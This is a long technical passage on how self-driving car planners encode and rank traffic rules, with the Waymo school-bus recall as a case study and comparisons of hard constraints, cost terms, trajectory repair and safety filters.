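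Large penalties can have the same effect as a ranking. If a delay can never exceed 600 seconds, a red-light penalty of 601 points outweighs it. But each further level of rules needs a penalty large enough to outweigh everything below it. With a dozen levels, each about 1,000 times heavier than the next, the top penalty is 10³³ times the bottom one. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so when a trajectory breaks a rule near the top, the points for the lowest rules are lost to rounding. Comparing trajectories one rule at a time avoids this.

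### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible kind of ranking at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Their rulebook has three ingredients:

- An outcome is a complete course of events, including the movements of the car and of every other road user.
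- A rule is a function that gives each outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule. Zero means full compliance.
- A priority order determines which rules outrank which. Two rules can share a rank, and the order can also leave two rules unranked against each other.

The definition of a better outcome follows from these:

```
x is at least as good as y if,
for every rule r with r(x) > r(y),
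some rule r' ranked above r has r'(x) < r'(y)
```

An outcome may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules are in a single order with no ties, this is the strict ranking described above.

Each rule measures how serious a violation is, so a planner that has to break a rule can still limit the severity. With a speed limit of 45 km/h, a yes-or-no rule would give a car that briefly touched 46 km/h the same score as one that drove at 90 throughout, so once a car had exceeded the limit, its planner would gain nothing by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash brakes as hard as it can. The temporal-logic formulas for German traffic law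 give only true or false, so they would need such a measure to work well in a rulebook.

A rulebook treats some outcomes as worse than others but forbids none, so unlike a set of hard constraints, it always leaves the planner an action to choose. Censi and colleagues designed it this way because a car that is about to crash still has to choose an action.

An example of the order in use has a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. In the table, 1 means a violation and 0 means compliance.

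| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook puts "do not get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, unranked against each other. Trajectory a is the worst because it violates the top rule. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. The rulebook does not rank b against c, because b violates clearance, c violates lane keeping, and neither rule ranks above the other. If engineers rank lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and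 if they rank clearance higher, it is c, d, b, a.

Censi and colleagues see this incompleteness as an advantage. An international rulebook could contain what every country agrees on, and each country or manufacturer could add detail. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference the earlier rulebook had settled: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others.

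The theorem does not cover adding a rule near the top of the ranking, which can reverse any number of earlier choices. If a country adopts a law on stopping for school buses, for example, engineers can't rank it below passenger comfort, so they must retest the car's behavior wherever the new rule applies.

### Tests on a car

Censi and colleagues tried different rulebooks in three situations on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe set up for driving on the left.

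In the first, they simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

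This second rulebook reproduces how Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assigns blame but leaves out its safe distances and proper response, although Censi and colleagues say it captures RSS fully. The test also shows a drawback of ranking fault first, because the car accepted the faster collision to avoid being responsible for a slower one.

In the second situation, the car had to overtake a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked first, it crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With lane keeping ranked first, it stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

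In the third, the car had to return to the left lane for a turn, but a stationary vehicle kept it from doing so at the proper distance from the intersection. The engineers gave the same rank to two rules, one against changing lanes near an intersection and one against sharp turning, and added their scores with a weight on the turning score. Changing the weight changed the path. Rulebooks therefore still use weights, but only among rules of equal importance, where a poor choice does less harm.

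These tests confirm that the planner follows the rule ranking it is given and that engineers can change its behaviour by reordering a few rules. The tests do not show that any of the rankings is good, because Censi and colleagues did not compare the paths with what human drivers do or what passengers and other road users would prefer. They also showed only a handful of situations.

nuTonomy's production software, which drove without human help in a limited area, had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the law in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to rare duties such as not frightening farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs that could conflict. Grouping makes that manageable, but most of those conflicts will never arise in testing.

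### Who may set the order

Censi and colleagues put the safety of people at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, and describe every priority in between as open to discussion. They argue that national or even global regulators, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then settle the rest as implementation details.

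That division is sensible, but few priorities are purely details. The rulebook above lets the manufacturer choose whether lane keeping or clearance comes first, and that choice determines how close a car passes to a stopped vehicle whose door may open. A planner needs a complete ranking of the rules to drive, so the company will fill every gap the regulator leaves. California's DMV has left a large gap because its safety exception doesn't rank the other rules.

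Censi and colleagues propose using recorded driving to learn values for some lower-priority rules, such as the minimum clearance, so that a car adapts to local custom. They say that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules still rank highest. That is true only if the top rules cover every danger. If they cover only collisions, a car could learn to pass cyclists at 30 centimetres without breaking them, even though it might hit a cyclist who wobbled.

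### What a ranking cannot express

Most drivers stuck behind a stopped truck would wait a little and then cross the solid line. A strict ranking of rules cannot produce this behavior, because any improvement on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. If "avoid delay" ranks above "do not cross a solid line", the car crosses the line even to save two seconds behind a truck that is about to pull away. If the order is reversed, the car waits indefinitely behind a truck that has broken down.

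Engineers can put the judgement into the rule itself. In Censi and colleagues' obstacle example, the top rule is about being blocked rather than delayed. Someone then has to define when a stopped truck counts as a blockage, perhaps after 20 seconds or when its hazard lights are on. This keeps the ranking simple by moving the difficult threshold into the predicate that defines a blockage.

Uncertainty causes a similar problem. The definition compares complete outcomes, but a planner only has estimates of them. If it ranks trajectories by expected harm to people, it will nearly always stay parked, because driving off adds a tiny risk that no gain in progress can outweigh. A planner can avoid this by treating risks below some threshold as zero, just as the clearance rule treats any distance above the minimum as full compliance. But choosing the threshold means trading safety against progress,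 which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

Priorities can also depend on the situation. A car should normally get out of the way of a school bus that is trying to pull out, but it has to stay stopped while children are getting off. A fixed rank for "do not impede buses" is enough only if the rule for stopped buses ranks above it or the rule about impeding contains an exception. In 2025, Waymo's cars mishandled this conflict.

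### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Georgia, where the case became public, has a similar law.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. No safety driver was on board. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and considered it very likely that similar incidents had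 already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its defect report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software has features meant to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Sometimes, while a car was yielding to a school bus, the software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

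The features already existed, but according to Waymo, the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software began to treat the car as being in the way during school-bus stops.

Waymo did not explain in the report how its planner compared the two duties, but a hypothetical example shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. Suppose the penalty for driving past a stopped school bus is 100 points, and the penalty for blocking a priority vehicle is 150 points multiplied by the probability that the car is in the way. If the old software put that probability at 10%, the penalty for waiting was 15 points and the car stayed. If the new software put it at 80%, the penalty for waiting was 120 points and the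 car drove on, even though the planner's penalty settings had not changed. Under a strict ranking with the school-bus rule on top, the car would have stayed at any probability.

The fault is hard to catch because it lies in how two features interact. Each could pass its own tests, since a car should stop for school buses and should make way for them. The priority between them mattered only when the software treated both duties as applying at once, which seems to have been rare before August.

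### From the hotfix to the recall

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event that the company later traced to the fault. In that event, also on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went on before the stop arm had retracted. This may have been a different encounter from the one in Atlanta, because the report gives no location and the Atlanta car stopped.

In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board reviewed the matter, including data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December.

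The recall covered 3,067 units of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It described the remedy as software that no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. In rulebook terms, Waymo ranked one rule above another. The new software also included other improvements around school buses that Waymo did not specify. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify and nothing left to install.

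The Austin Independent School District had meanwhile been collecting evidence from its buses. Its letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district in writing that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software.

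The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. Four days later, NHTSA asked the company in an email whether it would pause service during those hours (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 3 December, the agency sent a long list of questions, including under what circumstances a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus, what part remote staff play in that decision, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

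Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports Waymo's statement that the November updates had meaningfully improved performance. Waymo refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It has restricted service over other faults. For example, it cut back freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for cars entering construction zones, as NHTSA noted when acknowledging that later recall.

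### Violations after the fix

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, five more than about eight weeks earlier. Those weeks included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The rate per school week had probably fallen, but the cars were still illegally passing school buses with the remedy installed.

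The best-documented case happened on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin shortly before 8 a.m. when a westbound school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, but other drivers began to pass the bus.

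The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a human driver behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

Ranking the rules correctly would not have prevented this. The rule about staying stopped applies only if the bus's signals are active, and the agent had wrongly told the planner that they were not. The stop-sign formula has the same weakness, since it requires nothing of a car that has failed to detect the sign. The recall remedy addressed a conflict between two duties, but here the agent's answer had removed one of them.

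The software had stopped the car as a precaution and requested help, and the remote agent's answer also undid that precaution. A planner could treat such answers as evidence instead of instructions, and keep the car stopped while its cameras still detect a stop arm. That would rank the software's interpretation of the scene above the agent's, which creates another ranking problem, because remote staff are there partly to correct the software's misinterpretations.

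Koopman, a co-author of the study of RSS on ice and slopes, doubts in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the defect report explains the earlier incidents either. The report describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off, but Koopman points out that in many of the videos the Waymo car did not visibly slow down. Cars that did stop and go were generally not moving out of the way of the bus, and Koopman adds that they had no reason to, because a bus with its signals on is not about to leave.

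The stronger objection is that some cars never slowed, which a faulty priority between waiting and making way does not obviously explain. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, a different fault that would need a different remedy. The lack of visible repositioning is weaker evidence, because the software could have wrongly determined that the car was in the way and driven on to clear it.

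Koopman also compares Waymo with human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers for passing school buses, and about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive another. Waymo's 24 violations in a local fleet of about 200 cars come to 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. The comparison is rough because a robotaxi drives for most of the day and meets many more school buses than a private car does. The fair measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which is why NHTSA's question about the number of encounters matters. Koopman's figure for repeat offences is more informative. Drivers usually change their behaviour after a ticket, whereas ticketing one Waymo car changed nothing until the company had found the fault and updated the whole fleet.

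Koopman wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars can handle, and to keep away from them until it had proved a fix. This would have avoided the problem of ranking the rules but reduced service somewhat. The district had asked for much the same. In response, Waymo told a local television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure measures overall safety, and the cars could still handle one particular situation badly.

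### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says most of them happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports. It can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

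The fix could have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. The installation ended eight weeks after the first known event, and the query came almost a year later, after about 35 more school weeks. If the weekly number of incidents had fallen by three quarters, slightly more than half would still have come after the fix. Waymo's fleet was also growing, which would add encounters with buses. Calculating the rate requires the number of incidents, but NHTSA has marked the totals as confidential. The public part of its summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district.

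Whatever the rate, the majority undermines the account in the defect report, where Waymo attributed the behaviour to one software release and gave an end date for it. If the August change had been the whole cause, incidents should have nearly stopped after 17 November. The remote agent's mistake explains one of those that followed, and NHTSA is trying to establish what caused the others.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The absence of citations does not show that there were no violations, because a police officer or a camera on the bus has to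 catch the car before anyone can issue a citation. The first known event in Waymo's defect report did not lead to a citation.

The NTSB's investigation was also still open in November, according to St-Pierre. It began on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026), and the school district and Waymo are parties to it. The board's preliminary report of 3 March covers the other Austin incidents as well as the one on East Oltorf Street, and it does not name a probable cause. The board intends to issue safety recommendations, which Waymo would not be legally bound to follow.

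By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other faults. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes. The other was that cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand for them to do so, which resembles the school-bus case.

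## Enforcing a rule inside the planner

After engineers write a rule as a formula and decide which other rules outrank it, they have to make the car follow it. They can use a hard constraint, a cost term, a safety filter, or a check that rejects or repairs finished trajectories that break the rule. A yellow traffic light is a good test of all four methods because a rule that sounds obvious can leave the planner with no legal trajectory.

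### A yellow light 30 metres away

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and is 30 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow. The car covers 6.7 metres in the half second its software and brakes take to respond. To stop in the remaining 23.3 metres, it must brake at 13.4² / (2 × 23.3), or about 3.9 m/s². If engineers have limited the planner's braking to 3 m/s², for the comfort of the passengers and the safety of the car behind, the car needs 36.6 metres to stop, including the 6.7 metres it covers before braking.

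If a car is too close to the line when the light turns yellow, no trajectory satisfies both the rule "stop on yellow" and the braking limit. For example, a car braking at 3 m/s² might cross the line at about 6.3 m/s and stop 6.6 metres beyond it, in the path of cross traffic. If the same car kept its speed, it would reach the line after 2.2 seconds, when a typical light is still yellow. The rule therefore has to be "stop if you can, otherwise clear the junction".

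*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) splits this into conditions that software can test. The car can stop if its braking distance is no longer than the distance to the line. If it drives on, it must reach the line before the light turns red, leave the junction before the other road gets a green light, and be able to stop behind any stationary vehicle beyond the junction. If the junction is 20 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, the car in the example is clear 4.1 seconds after the light turns yellow. With three seconds of yellow, both roads must then stay red for at least 1.1 seconds.

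| Distance when the light changes | Braking needed | Time to the line at constant speed | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.1 m/s² | 3.7 s | Stop |
| 37 m | 3.0 m/s² | 2.8 s | Stop |
| 30 m | 3.9 m/s² | 2.2 s | Clear the junction |
| 15 m | 10.8 m/s² | 1.1 s | Clear the junction |

The rule works only if the yellow phase is long enough, an assumption that *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022) states explicitly. Here it must last at least 2.7 seconds, the time the car takes to cover 36.6 metres. If it lasted 2.5 seconds, a car 35 metres away could neither stop within its limit nor reach the line in time without speeding up, and rewording the rule would not help. The car must also know in advance how long the yellow lasts, from a map or an assumption, because its cameras show only the current colour.

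Engineers must also decide when the planner tests whether the car can stop. If a planner that minimises travel time repeats the test in every cycle, it would delay braking until the car can no longer stop and may legally drive on. For example, a car 37 metres away can stop, but if it delays braking by a tenth of a second, it is 35.7 metres away and cannot. Testing only once, when the light changes, prevents this.

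### Hard constraints in an optimiser

Many planners use model predictive control, which means they calculate the best trajectory for the next few seconds, drive the first fraction of a second of it, and then calculate again. The planner minimises a score made up of delay, discomfort and similar terms, and it considers only trajectories that meet the constraints. Engineers add a rule as a constraint by writing it as a margin that must never fall below zero. For a speed limit of 25 m/s, the margin is 25 m/s minus the car's speed.

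Rules such as the stop-sign formula are harder to add because they contain "or" and "once". The usual method gives the optimiser a yes-or-no variable for every predicate at every time step. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that computing time then grows exponentially.

*Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026) avoids this by making only the simplest rules hard constraints. Its planner looks three seconds ahead in 0.1-second steps. It must obey the speed limit and keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. The minimum distance applies to every path the prediction software supplies, so if another car might either yield or go, the plan must be safe in both cases. Larger preferred distances, giving way at intersections and staying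 in lane in a no-passing zone are cost terms.

The study compared three versions of the planner in simulation, with 50 random trials in each of six scenarios, including motorway merges, intersections and left turns.

| Version | Reached the goal without a violation | Broke a rule | Collided | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost terms only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 123 ms |
| Hard constraints only | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 99 ms |
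| Both | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 111 ms |

The version with only cost terms broke a rule in 20 of its 300 trials, 19 of them in a single scenario, a difficult left turn. There it reached its goal every time but collided in 18% of trials, because it gave up clearance to make progress. Cost terms were still useful when added to hard constraints, increasing the car's average closest distance to other vehicles from 4.4 to 5.9 metres.

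The guarantee is narrower than a reader might infer from the zeros. When the optimiser finds a solution, the trajectory keeps its distance from other vehicles for the next three seconds, provided they follow one of the predicted paths and the car moves as the model assumes. There is no guarantee that a solution will exist at the next step. In about a tenth of all steps, the car skipped the optimiser and used a simple manoeuvre that a separate check had approved. The experiment is also weak evidence about traffic law, because the duties to give way and not to pass were never hard constraints.

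Computing time is also a problem. The planner is supposed to produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds, but plans took 111 milliseconds on average, and 5% took more than 360. An earlier version of the same planner averaged 429 milliseconds.

If the constraints contradict each other, as with "stop on yellow" and the 3 m/s² limit, the optimiser returns no trajectory and the car's behaviour depends on the fallback. Manas and Paschke's planner first retries without the cost terms. This can help when the optimiser has run out of time, but it cannot resolve a contradiction between hard constraints. If the retry fails, the car uses an emergency manoeuvre. At the yellow light, emergency braking within the same limit would leave the car stopped in the junction.

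### Cost terms

A cost term needs the same information about the scene but always leaves the planner a trajectory to drive. Manas and Paschke multiply a weight by the square of the shortfall, so if the preferred clearance is 6 metres, the penalty for passing at 4 metres is four times the penalty for passing at 5. This does not guarantee compliance, because other gains can still outweigh the penalty. The version with only cost terms was not faster either.

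The shape of the penalty matters as much as its weight. At the yellow light, an engineer might penalise the square of the car's distance past the line. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² stops 6.6 metres past the line, while one that drives on is more than 10 metres past it after three seconds. The penalty is therefore lower for stopping in the junction, which is the worst outcome. A fixed penalty for crossing the line on yellow would be the same for both trajectories, so the planner would choose the one with less delay and drive through.

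Cost terms can also encode a strict ranking of rules. Halder and colleagues sort each rule's violations into a limited number of grades and store the grades in one whole number, with the most important rule's digits first. This avoids the rounding errors that very large penalties cause, and an ordinary optimiser can apply the ranking by minimising the number. In their example of a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane, a trajectory that hits the vehicle scores 48 and the best one scores 5.

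If two trajectories make slightly different progress but fall into the same grade, a less important rule decides between them. This can cause errors, which finer grades reduced in tests on 10,000 small artificial problems. Coarse grades could sometimes help, though. If all delays under 20 seconds share a grade, the car won't cross a solid line to save two seconds, as a strict ranking would make it do.

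### Rejecting and repairing trajectories

A planner can also generate many trajectories and discard the illegal ones. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed set of candidates, which a learned model scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress. Perception software removes candidates that would probably hit a detected object or leave the drivable surface, and the car drives the best remaining one. Other planners filter earlier. One described by Manas and colleagues retrieves the rules for the current scene and, in a no-passing zone, removes overtaking manoeuvres before it calculates any trajectory.

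Rejection works with any formula, however complicated, because the software only has to evaluate it on a finished trajectory. The car never drives a trajectory that failed the check. But the set of candidates may contain no legal trajectory even when one exists, and the software cannot easily distinguish that case from one where every manoeuvre is illegal.

Repair changes the part of the trajectory that breaks the rule. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the method has five steps:

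1. A monitor evaluates the formulas on the planned trajectory and finds the first moment at which it breaks one.
2. The software splits the broken rule into alternatives, any of which would satisfy it.
3. A logic solver selects an alternative, starting with those that seem easiest to make true.
4. The software calculates the latest moment at which braking, accelerating or steering could still achieve it, and keeps the original plan until then.
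5. It works out which positions the car can reach from there without breaking the rule, finds a smooth trajectory through them and checks the result. If this fails, the solver tries another alternative.

Lin and colleagues used the German stop-sign formula as an example. A car satisfies it if the stop line was never ahead, the line stays ahead, there is no stop sign, a working traffic light controls the junction, or the car has stood still for three seconds. The planned trajectory would have crossed the line three seconds in, without stopping. The solver first tried "the line was never ahead", which no manoeuvre can make true. It then tried "the line stays ahead", so the car kept its original plan for 2.4 seconds and then braked to a halt before the line.

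They compared repair with two methods that replan the whole trajectory: an optimiser with yes-or-no variables, and a planner that generates and rejects candidates. The comparison used 150 scenarios from German drone recordings in which a driver had broken a rule. The table shows how often each method found a legal trajectory. The times in brackets are for a single example of each kind.

| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at an intersection |
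|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5% (127 ms) | 98.9% (88 ms) | 75.0% (193 ms) |
| Optimiser | 97.7% (1,708 ms) | 69.7% (699 ms) | 33.3% (2,401 ms) |
| Candidates | 98.4% (1,408 ms) | 67.0% (218 ms) | 32.4% (1,812 ms) |

In the priority example, the planner that rejects illegal candidates found no legal option among its first 270 and needed 5,508 to find one. Repair took 114 milliseconds on average over all scenarios and stayed under 200 milliseconds in more than 96% of them. Some of its failures were unavoidable because the recorded driver had left no legal way out. Others came from approximations, especially of the area where two vehicles' paths cross.

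Changing the plan as late as possible produced smoother trajectories than starting the repair immediately in two cases, stop-line violations and combined distance and speed violations. It produced rougher trajectories for priority violations.

Lin and colleagues also installed the method in a Volkswagen van whose planner had no stop-line rule. The van stopped just before the line and waited about five seconds instead of three, because the sensor software slowed the computer. This was one demonstration of one rule, but it shows that the method can run alongside a car's other software.

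Because the software checks every repaired trajectory, it never returns one that it predicts will break the rule. It may return none, so the car still needs a fail-safe manoeuvre. For example, the solver cannot satisfy "stop on yellow" from 30 metres, but the corrected yellow-light rule also lets the car clear the junction.

### Safety filters

A filter can sit on top of any planner, even a neural network that nobody can verify. Hasuo describes the usual arrangement, the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives until a safety condition is about to fail and a simple controller then takes over. With Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the condition is that the car keeps a safe distance, and the simple controller carries out the proper response.

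*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states the guarantee that no collision follows if the proper response starts while the RSS condition still holds. The filter therefore has to look at least one planning cycle ahead so that it acts before the distance becomes too short. It returns control only when the condition holds with some margin, since otherwise the car could switch back and forth between controllers.

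Two studies from 2026 added filters to learned drivers and tested them on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of short simulated routes with rare hazards. Each route has a familiar version and an unfamiliar version with the same hazard but different objects.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) defines five rules covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. For a red light, a filter calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop before the line, √(2 × braking deceleration × distance to the line), and restricts the throttle or brakes accordingly. It then picks the permitted command closest to the one the driving model proposed. The calculation is small enough to run for every command.

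*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested three filters on a different driver. One brakes when the RSS distance is too short. The other two use model predictive control, one to adjust only speed and the other to adjust both speed and steering.

| Driver and filter | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| TFv6 with the five-rule filter | 92.3% | 81.3% |
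| SparseDriveV2 | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 with RSS braking | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 with speed control | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 with speed and steering control | 65.0% | 47.5% |

The results conflict, probably in part because the filters are designed differently. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' filter brakes only for obstacles on the driver's intended path, and it relaxes the rule when the driver is steering around something. A filter that brakes whenever the distance is short may block such a manoeuvre. The comparisons are also imperfect. The TFv6 figures without the filter come from a public leaderboard rather than a fresh run, so some of the gain may be variation between runs. *AutoAgent0* tested rivals to its own system, with one run per route.

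Waymo uses a similar filter on public roads, but describes its validation layer as AI-based, drawing on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker may recognise more kinds of violation than five formulas can, but the simplex proof does not apply to it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that public evidence for learned planners is still mostly benchmark results rather than safety certificates.

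### Cars that freeze

The five-rule filter cut the share of routes with a pedestrian collision from 6.3% to 3.0%, and collisions with vehicles and fixed objects also fell. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs hit the time limit. In one case the driver planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the filter stopped the car and kept it stopped because it could only forbid commands, not produce a safe path.

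Rejecting trajectories has the same effect. When *AutoAgent0* added a check that rejected unsafe plans, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. To address this, it adds a recovery planner. When every plan fails the check, a model that interprets images and text picks a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or passing on one side, and the software checks that trajectory too. Together with better object detection, this raised the success rate to 83.4%. However, adding recovery to the version that already had better detection increased collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because a car that moves past a blockage can hit something. The model also takes seconds to run, which is acceptable for a stationary car but not for one approaching a yellow light.

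Planning for every predicted path can also keep a car from moving. At an all-way stop, another car might go or wait. The trajectory that is safe in both cases is usually to wait, and if the other car's planner works the same way, neither car moves. Each additional prediction shrinks the set of permitted trajectories, so more cautious prediction software can make a car less able to drive.

A car can be overly cautious and still unsafe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, and in 71% of cases it waited several seconds after a pedestrian had finished crossing. It also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which its developers later fixed. Despite this caution, its estimated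 crash rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers.

### Braking late

A filter that intervenes only at its limit brakes harder than a planner that responds to the same problem early. A car travelling at 13.4 m/s towards a red light can stop with gentle braking of 1.5 m/s² if it starts 60 metres from the line. If the planner does not account for the light and the filter waits until the car can only just stop at 3 m/s², the car starts braking 30 metres away and must brake twice as hard. Any delay in the brakes then carries the car over the line.

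Giving the planner the filter's limits can prevent this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested a safety layer that passes its constraints to a learned planner. In one simulator, the planner sometimes changed lanes before the layer had to brake, and it completed 29 of 39 runs. In another, it replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early. Sending lane positions from the planner to the safety layer also helped, because the layer then made far fewer emergency stops for obstacles outside the car's lane and often just released the throttle.

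### Correct rules, wrong scene

All four methods apply the rule to the scene as the software perceives it. Suppose the car at the yellow light is 40 metres from the line when the light changes, so it can stop within its braking limit. If the software detects the change 0.4 seconds late, the car is by then less than 35 metres from the line, and under the rule it drives on. It reaches the line three seconds after the change. If the yellow phase lasts 2.8 seconds, the car runs a red light although its rule is correct.

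In the *AutoAgent0* experiments, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3% when the system used the simulator's exact data instead of its own perception of the scene. The rules and the driver stayed the same.

A filter that relies on the planner's perception shares the planner's perception errors. The five-rule filter takes most of its information from the network that drives the car. To reduce the risk of shared errors, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also let the filter brake for any solid object that the radar detects on the planned path, even if the network does not recognise it. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, and the filter stopped the car.

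Independent sensing does not help if the error enters after the sensors, as it did when Waymo's remote agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. If Waymo's validation layer accepted that answer as a fact about the scene, it would have found no violation to reject.

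## Tesla's rolling-stop feature and its recall

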